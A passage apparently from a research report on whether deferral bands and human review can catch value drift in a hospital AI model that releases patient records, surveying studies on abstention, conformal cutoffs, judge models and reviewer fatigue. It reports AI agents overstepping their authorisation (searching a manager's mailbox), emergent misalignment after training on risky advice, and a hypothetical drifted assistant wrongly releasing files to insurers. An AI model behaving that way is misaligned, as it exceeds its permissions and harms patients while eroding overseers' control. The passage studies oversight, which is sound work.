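Without the hint, the model chose correctly in only about 84 per cent of cases. It still did the arithmetic properly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually putting it at 75 to 85 per cent. At the cost ratio of four, where the exact figure mattered most, it chose correctly in only 48 to 68 per cent of cases. An assistant with drifted values would have the same problem, since it could weigh costs perfectly and still start from the wrong number.

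### Deferral as a learned answer

Some designers make deferral a separate answer. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a small language model to answer YES, NO or TBD, where TBD means that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The examples paired a statement with a claim. For instance, the statement that a manager "approved one new project" doesn't establish whether the manager approved all of them, so the right answer is TBD.

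Unlike a band, the model can learn to recognise missing evidence, even in cases where it would otherwise answer with high confidence. Chandrasekaran's model was right on 82.6 per cent of 44,597 test cases. Its most common mistake was to answer YES when the right answer was TBD, which happened 1,729 times, with an average confidence of 0.74. In all, it answered YES or NO to about a fifth of the cases it should have deferred.

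The disadvantage is that training can now move the edges directly. Suppose the assistant gives release, refusal and deferral the weights e^(βd/2), e^(−βd/2) and e^b, and picks the largest. It defers when

|d| < 2b/β

With β = 5 and b = 0.2, the band runs from d = −0.08 to d = +0.08, as before. If later training rewards the assistant for finishing tasks and b falls to 0, the band disappears, even though d hasn't changed for any request. Chandrasekaran keeps another set of thresholds outside the model, so that operators can send more cases to a human without retraining. Those thresholds would restore some of the lost deferrals, but they apply to probabilities that the same training has changed.

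Other studies show that ordinary training can remove a model's habit of abstaining. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took two language models that reliably said they didn't know when asked about things they couldn't know. They trained the models on new facts, some fictional and some from recent news, then asked them unanswerable questions unrelated to those facts. After standard training of the whole model, human judges found that neither model ever admitted ignorance. Even with a method meant to teach models to admit ignorance, they did so at most 19 per cent of the time.

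Shen and colleagues' own method kept the figure at 95 per cent or above. It freezes most of the model and penalises changes in how the model answers the same questions about made-up names. So the loss isn't inevitable, but developers have to know it can happen and train against it.

Training in reasoning can have a similar effect. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that two models trained to reason, both now old, abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they were built from. Training a model to abstain does not necessarily make it better at telling when to, either. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a small model that developers had trained this way. It abstained correctly on 89.3 per cent of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7 per cent, but it attempted only 43.6 per cent of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted was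 about the same as before. The training had mostly moved the edge, and other training could move it back.

### Fixed edges on changing scores

Keeping the edges in a separate program protects them from changes in b, but not from changes in the score. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, measured how quickly a fixed cutoff becomes outdated. They used conformal prediction, in which a system gives the set of all answers whose probability is above a cutoff. Designers choose the cutoff so that the set contains the right answer at a target rate, here 90 per cent. Conformal coverage is the actual rate at which the set contains the right answer. The assistant should defer if its set contains both release and refusal, and can act if the set contains only one of them.

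Shihab and colleagues trained five models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task after another, keeping each initial cutoff fixed. In the worst case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 over five tasks, while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Across all five models and seven series of tasks, coverage fell by 20.6 points on average and accuracy by 5.4. The models' first choices were nearly as good as before, but their probabilities had changed enough that the old cutoff no longer maintained the original coverage.

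A single training step could do this. After Pythia-1.4B learned to classify the sentiment of short texts, its coverage on an unrelated task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, dropped from 0.87 to 0.34, while its accuracy on that task changed by only two points. The averages are better evidence, because these figures come from one run and the accuracy started at about 0.30, no better than guessing among three answers, so it had little room to fall.

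The edges of a band can therefore fail before the system's decisions visibly change, and methods that protect accuracy are not enough to prevent this. Shihab and colleagues tried ten such methods, and coverage still fell by 22 to 30 points.

The same result could help detect change early. Suppose the hospital keeps 200 requests with known correct answers and checks coverage on them after every update. Chance moves measured coverage by about two points, so a fall from 0.92 to 0.61 would be unmistakable. A three-point fall in accuracy on the same requests could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

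The known cases can also be used to correct the cutoff. Shihab and colleagues run the updated model on them, give each right answer a surprise score that is higher when the model assigns it a lower probability, and list the scores from lowest to highest. With 200 cases and a target of 90 per cent, the new cutoff is the 181st score. If the next request comes from the same source as the 200, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so it will be at or below the cutoff at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds however much the model has changed, as long as it wasn't trained on the 200 cases.

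Resetting cutoffs this way, with 200 cases for each task, cut the average loss of coverage from 20.6 points to 1.5. The hardest series of tasks for Llama-3 8B shows how much the details matter:

| Way of resetting the cutoff | Loss of coverage in points |
|---|---|
| No reset | 33.1 |
| One cutoff, from the latest task's cases | 12.8 |
| One cutoff, from all tasks' cases together | 5.6 |
| A cutoff for each task, 50 cases each | 4.8 |
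| A cutoff for each task, 200 cases each | 1.8 |
| A cutoff for each task, 1,000 cases each | 0.6 |

A single cutoff that is right on average can still be too strict for some tasks and too loose for all the others. The hospital would do better with separate sets of known cases for insurers, relatives and debt collectors, even if each set were small.

### Resetting without known answers

Some changes in a score can be undone without known answers, which are expensive to obtain. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained a small language model on its own answers for five rounds. Its accuracy barely changed, from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent, but its confidence, which they had first calibrated, ended 4.9 points above its accuracy. Among the fifth of answers it was most confident in, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent.

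Most of this rise in confidence came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from a common text-generation method that leaves out unlikely words. In one run that avoided both, the uncertainty in the model's generated answers stayed level, so developers may be able to prevent some of this drift.

They can also correct much of it afterwards by dividing the model's internal scores by a constant, called the temperature. For the assistant, this amounts to lowering β. Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature that made the model's average uncertainty match the calibrated original's. For all but one of the training methods they tried, this worked nearly as well as choosing it using known answers.

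The correction helps much less with value drift, because lowering β doesn't change which way the assistant leans. If drift has moved the insurer's request to d = +0.30, a temperature of 4 would lower its score from 0.82 to 0.59, just inside the band, but it would also put into the band every request that the assistant rightly releases at d = +0.30.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) corrects one model's confidence by comparing it with another's, which requires the second model to be roughly calibrated already. Designers need a prior reason to trust that model, or a small set of known answers to help them choose it.

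### Certified cutoffs

Saeed and colleagues tested whether a stronger guarantee would survive changes in deployment. They worked with decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed list of options. To certify a cutoff, they checked candidates from strict to permissive on cases with known answers. A candidate passed if they could be 90 per cent confident that the model's error rate on the cases it answered was below a target. They stopped at the first failure and kept the last cutoff that passed.

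The guarantee holds only for cases like those used in the check. To see what happened elsewhere, Saeed and colleagues moved the models to nine new settings, such as unfamiliar subjects and differently worded options, with three training runs each. The target was an error rate of at most 10 per cent. This is how many of the 27 tests exceeded it:

| What the cutoff applied to | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
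|---|---|---|
| A learned mix of several signs of uncertainty | 5 | 3 |
| The probability of the top option | 15 | 5 |
| Conformal sets | 14 | 9 |

Conformal sets guarantee coverage, not a low error rate, so their poor result is unsurprising. The ordinary score, which is the probability of the top option, did much worse on the smaller model, although the certification was the same. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single cutoff on this probability doesn't carry over between tasks with different numbers of options.

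With a stricter target of 5 per cent, one version of the system had no failures, but only because it answered almost nothing. Too few known cases were available to certify a useful cutoff, so the system deferred every request in five of six runs, even in the familiar setting. An edge that moves this far is safe only if the hospital has enough staff to review every request.

One detector, which measured how far new inputs lay from familiar ones, caught 97 or 98 per cent of complete changes of subject after about a dozen cases, but at most 1 per cent of changes in how common each correct answer was. The answer counts mentioned earlier caught 95 per cent of these latter changes with the smaller model and 99 per cent with the larger, after about 36 cases. However, they gave false alarms in 6 and 10 per cent of unchanged streams, rather than the intended 5 per cent.

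These tests changed the cases and kept the model the same, so they are only indirect evidence about value drift. A detector that looks only at requests would miss value drift, because the requests don't change when the model's values do.

Saeed and colleagues also had the system switch to a stricter cutoff after an alarm. A stricter cutoff does little about mistakes made with very high confidence, and the models made many confident mistakes on a set of exam questions. On that set, the share of streams with too many errors fell from 98 to 44 per cent for the smaller model, but only from 100 to 84 per cent for the larger one.

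After retraining the models on new tasks, the researchers certified new cutoffs with 160 known cases per task. This worked well on requests that often fitted none of the options offered, where the smaller model went from deferring every request to answering 44.5 per cent, with 4.5 per cent errors. On its original tasks, however, its error rate was 11.6 per cent, above the target. On financial news, the two models gave only 5 and 22 answers, and got 2 and 6 of them wrong (40 and 27 per cent). Saeed and colleagues call certification on 160 cases fragile.

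### A judge with its own scores

A separate judge removes the direct link between the assistant's values and the edges. If the hospital never retrains the judge, the judge will score the insurer's request at 0.18 however far the assistant drifts. The hospital could defer any request on which the judge and the assistant disagree, and track how often they do. The judge must read the original request, because a summary by the assistant could reflect the drift.

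Such a judge can be cheap. Jev, the decision model in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, scored 1.7 points lower than GPT-6 but cost 277 times less, at about four cents per thousand judgements.

A different model doesn't necessarily make different mistakes, however. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev with three general-purpose language models on 5,003 judgements of essays, chat replies and other texts that humans had also rated. On the mistakes that Jev made most confidently, 96.0 per cent of the other models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if the errors had been independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the mistakes too. Passing the decision models' uncertain cases to another model improved accuracy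 by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

This is a serious problem if the hospital hopes that a judge will catch errors the assistant has had from the start. It matters less for value drift, because a change in the assistant after deployment shouldn't appear in a judge that hasn't been updated. That protection would weaken if the hospital updated both models with the same feedback, which could shift both in the same direction.

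### Whose answers reset the edges

Recalibration can follow a drifting model only if someone supplies right answers, and for value drift those answers have to reflect the original values. Suppose every d has risen by 0.20 with β = 5. The hospital wants to put the edges back where the chance that release is right, by the original values, is 0.4 and 0.6. Where they end up depends on who answered the known cases:

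| Source of the answers | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| People who judge by the original values | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| People whose values have drifted half as far | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| The drifted assistant | 0.40 | 0.60 |

For example, a request that started at d = −0.05, with a score of 0.44, belonged in the band but now scores 0.68. It still goes to a human if the edges are based on the original values, but if they are based on the assistant's own answers, the assistant releases the record and the check shows its scores as perfectly calibrated.

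If some kinds of request have drifted and others haven't, no single pair of edges suits them all. An insurer's request now at 0.68 may have started at 0.44, while a relative's may have been at 0.68 all along and be safe to release. This is another reason to reset the edges separately for each kind of requester.

Random mistakes in the answers do less harm. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022), Einbinder, Bates and colleagues set a cutoff for classifying images using one person's labels, which differed from the majority view of about 50 people on 5 per cent of images. Coverage rose from the intended 90 per cent to about 93, because random errors make a model look less reliable than it is and so make the cutoff more cautious. But when they relabelled rare answers as the most common one in simulated data, coverage fell below the target. People or models with drifted values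 would also make one-sided errors, mostly in favour of release.

The hospital could easily collect such answers by accident if it used the assistant's past decisions, requesters' satisfaction ratings, or the verdicts of another model trained on similar feedback. Even reviewers' decisions are safe only if the reviewers' standards haven't shifted. Answers that people recorded before deployment, and that developers have kept out of training, would be safer. But those answers may not cover debt collectors, and some will become wrong when privacy law changes. The hospital will then need to add new cases, and whoever answers them will help set the edges.

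## Whether drift is slow enough to be caught inside the band

Well-placed edges don't help if a request never scores between them. The warning times above hold only if d rises smoothly, by 0.01 a week, but deployed systems mostly change in steps, when a provider releases an update, an operator edits the instructions, or an agent stores a new memory. The assistant might refuse the insurer's request on Monday, receive an update overnight, and release the file on Tuesday.

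### The chance of landing in the band

With β = 10, the band from 0.4 to 0.6 is 0.081 wide in d. Call this width w, and suppose that d for some request rises in equal steps of size u. At some step, d passes the lower edge for the first time. One step earlier it was below the edge, so now it can't be more than u above it. If the starting point is random, every distance from 0 to u is equally likely, and the request lands in the band if that distance is less than w. So:

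chance of landing in the band = w/u, up to a maximum of 1

| Step in d | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 81% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 41% | 20% | 4% |

The insurer's request starts at d = −0.30. Steps of 0.1 take it to −0.20, −0.10 and then 0, where a human sees it. A single step of 0.4 from the same start takes it straight to +0.10, and the assistant releases the file.

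Large steps don't change the average time that requests spend in the band. If drift averages 0.01 a week, steps of 0.4 come every 40 weeks. With β = 10, about one request in five lands in the band and stays there for 40 weeks, while the rest skip it. The average is 8.1 weeks, the same as for smooth drift. But a hospital that needs five weeks to notice and respond would catch every request in time with smooth drift, and only about a fifth of them with steps of 0.4. The average speed of drift, v in the warning-time formula, therefore isn't enough to tell whether a band will work.

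The average step size can also mislead. Suppose nine updates each raise d by 0.01, a tenth raises it by 0.31, and the pattern repeats. The average step is 0.04, about half the width of the band, but the tenth update covers most of the distance and has a 57 per cent chance of jumping over the whole band.

A leap is at least visible when there are many requests. In the earlier example with two clusters of requests, a single step of 0.4 equals 40 weeks of steady drift. The deferral rate jumps from 0.4 to 9.8 per cent, which would be hard to miss at 1,000 requests a week. But by then the assistant is granting 72 per cent of the requests it should refuse. Even if someone notices on the first day, it releases about 720 files during the two weeks needed to respond.

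### Why copies cross together

Suppose that 100 clerks handle these requests and all of them are slowly becoming more lenient. Each starts to approve the insurer's requests at a different time, spread evenly over a year. If someone notices when the first clerk starts and takes five weeks to retrain everyone, about ten more will have started by then. The first approvals therefore give warning before most of the clerks have started.

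An assistant running as 100 copies of one model gives no such warning. The copies share the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so they all have the same d for the insurer's request, and one update moves all 100 past the edge.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies of a model don't behave identically, but they can behave very similarly. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models office and computing tasks that they could complete within their permissions but that also offered a tempting shortcut outside them. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra details. Each model attempted the tasks four times. Three models overstepped in more than half of their runs. On tasks where one of these three overstepped at all, it did so in 83 to 86 per cent of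 attempts on average. The weights didn't change between attempts, so this is evidence only that copies behave alike. If they do, and they all receive the same update, it follows that they will also drift together.

Developers can get an early warning by updating five of the 100 copies first and comparing them with the other 95, though they would have to wait until insurers had sent those five enough requests. One kind of request can also give developers early warning about another. If d for relatives' requests is already −0.10, small steps will push those requests into the band well before the insurer's, but a step of 0.4 would move both at once.

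Copies that keep separate memories are more like the clerks, since each can drift at its own pace. The first copy to cross an edge of the band can then serve as a warning about the others, but correcting it doesn't correct them.

### Models that change under the same name

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT models respond to users who seem delusional or believe in conspiracies. Another model played the user for 20 turns, and graders scored harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help. In an existing benchmark, run in mid-August 2025 with the same 14 opening prompts, the chat version of GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model name in early October, their human graders scored helpful behaviour about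 2.6 times as high as harmful. GPT-4o behaved much the same on both dates.

The name refers to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so one or more updates probably caused the change. It was an improvement, but a change of that size in the other direction could easily skip over a band. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), put the change and the band on the same scale, where the band from 0.4 to 0.6 is 0.81 wide whatever β is. Harmful behaviour fell from about 91 to 28 per cent of the total, a step of about 3.3, so a step of that size would have about a one in four chance of landing in the band. The comparison is loose, because amounts of behaviour aren't probabilities and the change may have come in several updates.

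Some other models barely changed over a similar period. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) repeated a set of simulated shopping choices in early August and late September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change, but Gemini 2.5 Flash became more inclined to pick products from the top row of the page.

A model may change even under a dated name, which should make it more stable. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate agents that adapt to feedback. In May 2026, a measure of how strongly some of the agents' preferences affected others averaged 1.176 over eight runs. In June, with the same protocol and model name, it was exactly zero in all eight. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, but exact zeros in every run could also mean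 that something in the test had broken.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, also found that a model changed while its name stayed the same. One component of its answering habits halved in seven weeks, while another held steady.

Daily sampling shows the pace of drift much better. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same political actions twice a day in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. For Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus, scores given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. These four differed from other models by 0.67 to 0.88 points on the same day. Mistral's scores moved by as much as 1.0 point because the system behind the chatbot changed during the study.

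Some of the smaller differences were noise. Every model's answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, probably because the questions came in a different order each day. News about the election may also have changed the answers without any change in the models' values.

### Changes from one release to the next

Models' moral values differ between releases. Kaplan cites a study by Naser (2026) that traced them across releases of 14 models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found shifts between successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models, and between base models and the versions trained to follow instructions. Values can also worsen partway through training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found that the open model Olmo-3 became less safe after a stage of training on preferences between pairs of answers.

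None of this shows whether values changed smoothly between releases. But a hospital that replaces one release with the next gets the whole change in a day, even if the change was gradual during the developer's training.

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on trustworthiness benchmarks. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 points between neighbouring generations, compared with 2.2 points expected by chance, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse. If a model's score for one kind of request fell from 85 to 77 per cent, the step in log-odds would be 0.53, too small to skip the band. A fall from 97 to 89 per cent would be a step of 1.39, with a 59 per cent chance of landing in a band that lay in its path. But a benchmark average can hide much larger changes for particular kinds of request.

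### Sudden changes during training

Training can change a model abruptly. As the previous section described, one round of training cut a small model's conformal coverage by 53 points. Researchers have also reported sudden changes in emergent misalignment. This happens when training on narrowly harmful material, such as bad financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Some researchers found a sharp turn in the model's internal representations at about the same time, which might serve as a warning.

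Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this by training the open model Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also tried the opposite order. At intervals, they asked each model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model grade the answers.

Misaligned answers rose sharply as soon as training on risky advice began. The model was then trained on safe advice, with answers much longer than the risky ones. It seemed to recover after only 40 examples, and a second round of risky advice had little effect. When Rao and colleagues matched the answer lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

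The internal warning sign was also unreliable. In one run, the direction in which training was changing the model turned sharply at step 200, but the turn didn't coincide with a rise in misaligned answers and didn't recur in later phases. The direction swung back and forth throughout, whether the model was getting better or worse, so a hospital couldn't rely on it to predict a leap.

How researchers measure a change can also make it look more sudden than it is. Rao and colleagues counted a coherent answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. If a model's typical score fell slowly from 35 to 25, the count of misaligned answers would jump as the score passed 30. Reasoning can have a similar effect. In Kaplan's tests, it hid steady drift until nearly all the training data were harmful.

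### Settings, memories and long sessions

Changing one setting, without any training, can have a large effect on a system's decisions even when its underlying ratings of the options hardly move. Huang asked models to judge 18 moral dilemmas, both by rating each course of action and by answering yes-or-no questions. When Claude Opus 5 went from no reasoning to maximum reasoning, its ratings moved by 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its yes-or-no answers moved by 0.32 on the same scale, towards accepting harm for a greater good.

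Memories can also change behaviour abruptly. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents biased memories of earlier conversations, then checked the settings they chose when using software tools. The agents chose worse settings in 38 to 83 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 12 per cent when the memories were neutral. The study compared agents with and without biased memories, so it doesn't show what happens as they build up one by one.

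Undoing the original change may not be enough to reverse the drift. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), changing two sentences of an agent's self-description immediately and substantially altered the agent's wording. The researchers restored the old description after the agent had stored 50 memories, but the agent's wording stayed nearly as far from the original as before, perhaps because of the memories. If so, the response time r in the warning-time formula would have to include the time needed to find and clear them.

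*ContextEcho* (2026) tracked the personas of four Claude models through long coding sessions. It measured them at eight points between steps 1 and 1,500 and counted a shift of more than 0.30 as drift. Sonnet 4.5 had shifted by 0.68 at step 1. Sonnet 4.6 had shifted by 0.04 at step 5 and by 0.68 at step 25. Opus 4.1 never passed the threshold. An earlier pilot with five samples per point had found an immediate shift of 0.60 in Haiku 4.5, but with 25 samples the shift at step 1 was 0.24, which was indistinguishable from zero.

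Cao and colleagues recorded when agents overstepped during a task. Agents that gathered data they shouldn't have mostly did so between 20 and 50 per cent of the way through. Doing more than the user had asked, or carrying on for too long, was most common between 60 and 80 per cent. Often an authorised step returned a detail that made an unauthorised one seem natural. Such a task may last only minutes, so a warning that takes weeks to act on is no help. A band could still work if it stopped the agent before the next action and asked a human.

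*Agent Drift* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline of drift, but it comes from a simulation. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and an index of the agents' stability later fell more than twice as fast as it had at first. If drift in real agents accelerated in the same way, requests that entered the band later would cross it more quickly.

These studies differ in what they measured and in whether they could distinguish a slow crossing from a leap:

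| Study | What it measured | Slow crossing or leap? |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | Behaviour | Can't tell from two dates |
| *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* | Behaviour | Can't tell from two dates |
| *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* | Behaviour | Can't tell from two dates |
| *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* | Political judgements, which partly reflect values | Can tell, from daily samples |
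| Naser | Values | Can't tell between editions |
| *Do LLMs Have Values?* | Values | Can't tell between releases |
| *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* | Values | Can't tell within a training stage |
| Fan and colleagues | Behaviour | Can't tell between generations |
| Rao and colleagues | Behaviour and internal changes | Can tell during training, though the grading cutoff exaggerates leaps |
| Huang | Moral judgements and answering habits | Can't tell from a comparison of two settings |
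| *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* | Behaviour | Can't tell from with-and-without tests |
| *Layered Mutability* | Output style | Shows an immediate change after an edit |
| *ContextEcho* | Persona | Can tell roughly, from eight points |
| Cao and colleagues | Behaviour | Shows when an agent overstepped, but not whether its score had been rising |
| *Agent Drift* | Simulated behaviour | Gradual by assumption |

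### Measuring a step before taking it

A hospital that installs its own updates can measure how large the next step will be by running the new version on recent requests, without acting on the answers, and comparing d before and after. If the update would move insurers' requests by 0.4, the hospital finds out before any file goes out.

The original version could also serve as the separate judge described in the previous section. A human would then decide every request that the original would refuse and the new version would release. Each new version has to be compared with the original, because comparing it with the version just before it would flag a kind of request only at the update that changed the decision from refuse to release, and later versions would release such requests without review.

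This doesn't work when the provider can change the model behind a name without notice, because the hospital can't test the new version first. An agent that stores memories as it works has the same problem, unless something checks each memory before the agent uses it.

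## Whether the people who receive deferred cases notice and correct drift

A request that falls in the band only goes into a queue. The assistant improves only if a reviewer judges the request, someone compares it with earlier ones, and the developers act on the comparison.

### One request at a time

With β = 10 and d rising by 0.01 a week, the insurer's request enters the band in week 26. Suppose the insurer asks every week and reviewers correctly refuse nine times in a row. In week 35 the request leaves the band and the assistant releases the file. The band has prevented four or five wrong releases, but nobody has learned that the assistant's values are changing. The reviewers notice only that insurers' requests have stopped coming.

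The trend is visible only across many requests. In the earlier example with requests spread evenly, the share of deferrals that deserve approval falls from about 50 to 31 per cent over eight weeks. If five reviewers split the 81 deferrals a week, each handles about 16, approving 8 at first and 5 at the end. Chance alone often moves such a count by two, so the fall is easy to miss.

Suppose a reviewer keeps a running total from the week the drift starts and reports a problem once approvals are three standard errors below half. One reviewer's total would typically reach that threshold in week 10. By then, every request that was in the band at the start would have left it. A combined total for all five reviewers would reach the threshold in week 6. If nobody adds up the decisions, the band still prevents individual mistakes but doesn't alert anyone to the drift.

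### What the deferral rate leaves out

A hospital can know exactly how many requests it defers without knowing whether deferring them does any good. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, point out that a deferral rate "says nothing about what happens to deferred cases". Their method for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for deployment measures the agent and its reviewers together:

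reliability = x·a + (1 − x)·h

Here x is the share of cases the agent decides by itself, a is its success rate on those cases, and h is the reviewers' success rate on the rest.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 AI systems that audited patient records, for example to check whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a scan. Each system gave a verdict on 750 cases and stated its confidence. They counted cases below a confidence threshold as going to a clinician, but no clinician reviewed them. They assumed that h was 90 per cent, so no threshold could raise the overall reliability above 90 per cent.

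They also calculated how low h could fall before each system missed a reliability target of 76 per cent, with an allowance for chance. Five of the systems sent similar shares of cases to reviewers:

| System | Share of cases sent to reviewers | Lowest h that meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 33.9% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.1% | 78.7% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 38.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 80.5% |
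| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 89.0% |

Reviewers who got 80 per cent of these cases right would be good enough for only two of the five systems. Chatrath and colleagues add that h may depend on which cases the system sends. Value drift changes those cases by filling the queue with requests that reviewers rarely used to see.

### How closely people look

Some of the best field data on approvals comes from Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93 per cent. Most commands are harmless, so high approval rates don't prove that people are careless.

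Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test measured. They were also working in a test environment instead of on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was comparing human approval with one of its own products, which replaces that approval.

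Hospital reviewers, whose main job is to check requests, would probably do better. But if they refused only 13.6 per cent of the insurer's requests, they would let through about eight of the nine. A single cutoff would let through four or five, because it would release the insurer's file for only half of the crossing time. The band therefore reduces wrong releases only if reviewers refuse more than half of the insurer's requests.

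Even careless reviewers might start an investigation. If each of the nine requests independently has a 13.6 per cent chance of being refused, the chance that reviewers refuse at least one is 73 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance for each request, it is 37 per cent. But one refusal among eight approvals looks like a difference of opinion, so it would lead to an investigation only if someone asked why it happened.

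### How many reviews a person can do well

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who tires. An AI model scored 125 actions proposed by a coding agent for risk, and the simulated reviewer checked every action that scored above a threshold. Turan had labelled 83 of the actions as needing a human's approval or an outright block. The reviewer catches all of these up to a capacity of C reviews. Beyond that, the chance of catching one at review number ℓ is

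r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02(ℓ − C))

so it falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 per cent. Turan then looked for the escalation rate (the share of actions sent to the reviewer) that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when the reviewer checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
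| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 50, a reviewer who checks everything is down to 20 per cent by the 90th action and stays there for the last 35. The extra reviews do harm because each one leaves the reviewer with less attention for dangerous actions that come later.

Turan assumed the reviewer's fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, and says that the harm from extra reviews follows directly from that curve. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never rests, and all the results come from one small set of deliberately difficult actions.

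The same reasoning applies to the width of a band. A wider band takes longer to cross, but it also sends reviewers more requests. Suppose one person reviews the whole queue in the even example, five days a week. This reviewer has a capacity of 25 reviews a day, follows Turan's rate of decline, and recovers fully overnight. Suppose also that the insurer asks once a week and nobody corrects the assistant while d rises from −0.22 to +0.22 over 44 weeks.

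| Band | Reviews a day | Weeks to cross | Wrong requests caught in review | Files wrongly released to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 16 | 8.1 | 100% | 18 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 34 | 16.9 | 97% | 14 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 55 | 27.7 | 83% | 13 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 88 | 43.9 | 60% | 17 |

The widest band takes 16 weeks longer to cross than the next widest, but more files go out. This is because the reviewer now misses two in five wrong requests. A second reviewer would cut the number of files released from 17 to about 4. The hospital should choose the width of the band and the number of reviewers together.

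Drift can also increase reviewers' workload just when careful review matters most. In the two-cluster example, deferrals rise from about 4 a week to 157 by week 30. A hospital that had planned for 4 a week would have given its reviewers other work long before then.

### Deferring less to a tired reviewer

Another way to deal with fatigue is to send reviewers fewer cases when their accuracy drops. Mou and colleagues train a system to decide whether to defer based on the case and on whether the expert got recent deferred cases right, and they compare it with ordinary learning to defer.

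The tests used simulated experts. In one, the experts' accuracy followed that of three real people who had labelled photographs, and the new method raised the share of correct answers from 90.4 to 93.7 per cent, from 91.5 to 93.7, and from 93.9 to 94.8. In another, a simulated radiologist grew less accurate during each working day, and a measure of how well the system identified problems on chest X-rays rose from 0.792 to 0.836, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the experts' accuracy at spotting hateful posts declined steadily, the gain was 1.35 percentage points.

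Mou and colleagues also replayed the three people's actual answers to 200 photographs each. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the improvement came from learning in advance how each person's accuracy usually changed. In the simulated version of this test, withholding all feedback on recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points.

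Mou and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues as evidence that such changes can be large. In that study, 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops. Specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that readers correctly clear, was 82.74 per cent early in the morning and 71.70 per cent late in the morning. Lower specificity means more false alarms, not more missed cancers. At the hospital, the equivalent would be reviewers turning down more legitimate requests as the morning goes on, which would delay patients' relatives but wouldn't send files to insurers.

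The method has a serious drawback for value drift. As the reviewer's record worsens, the model decides more cases by itself, and Mou and colleagues warn that this weakens human oversight if the model is wrong. Also, if the hospital marks reviewers' decisions by the drifted assistant's standards, a reviewer who keeps refusing the insurer will look unreliable, and the system will send that reviewer fewer requests. Since files stay locked during review, the hospital would do better to hold requests until the reviewer has rested.

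### From a refusal to a correction

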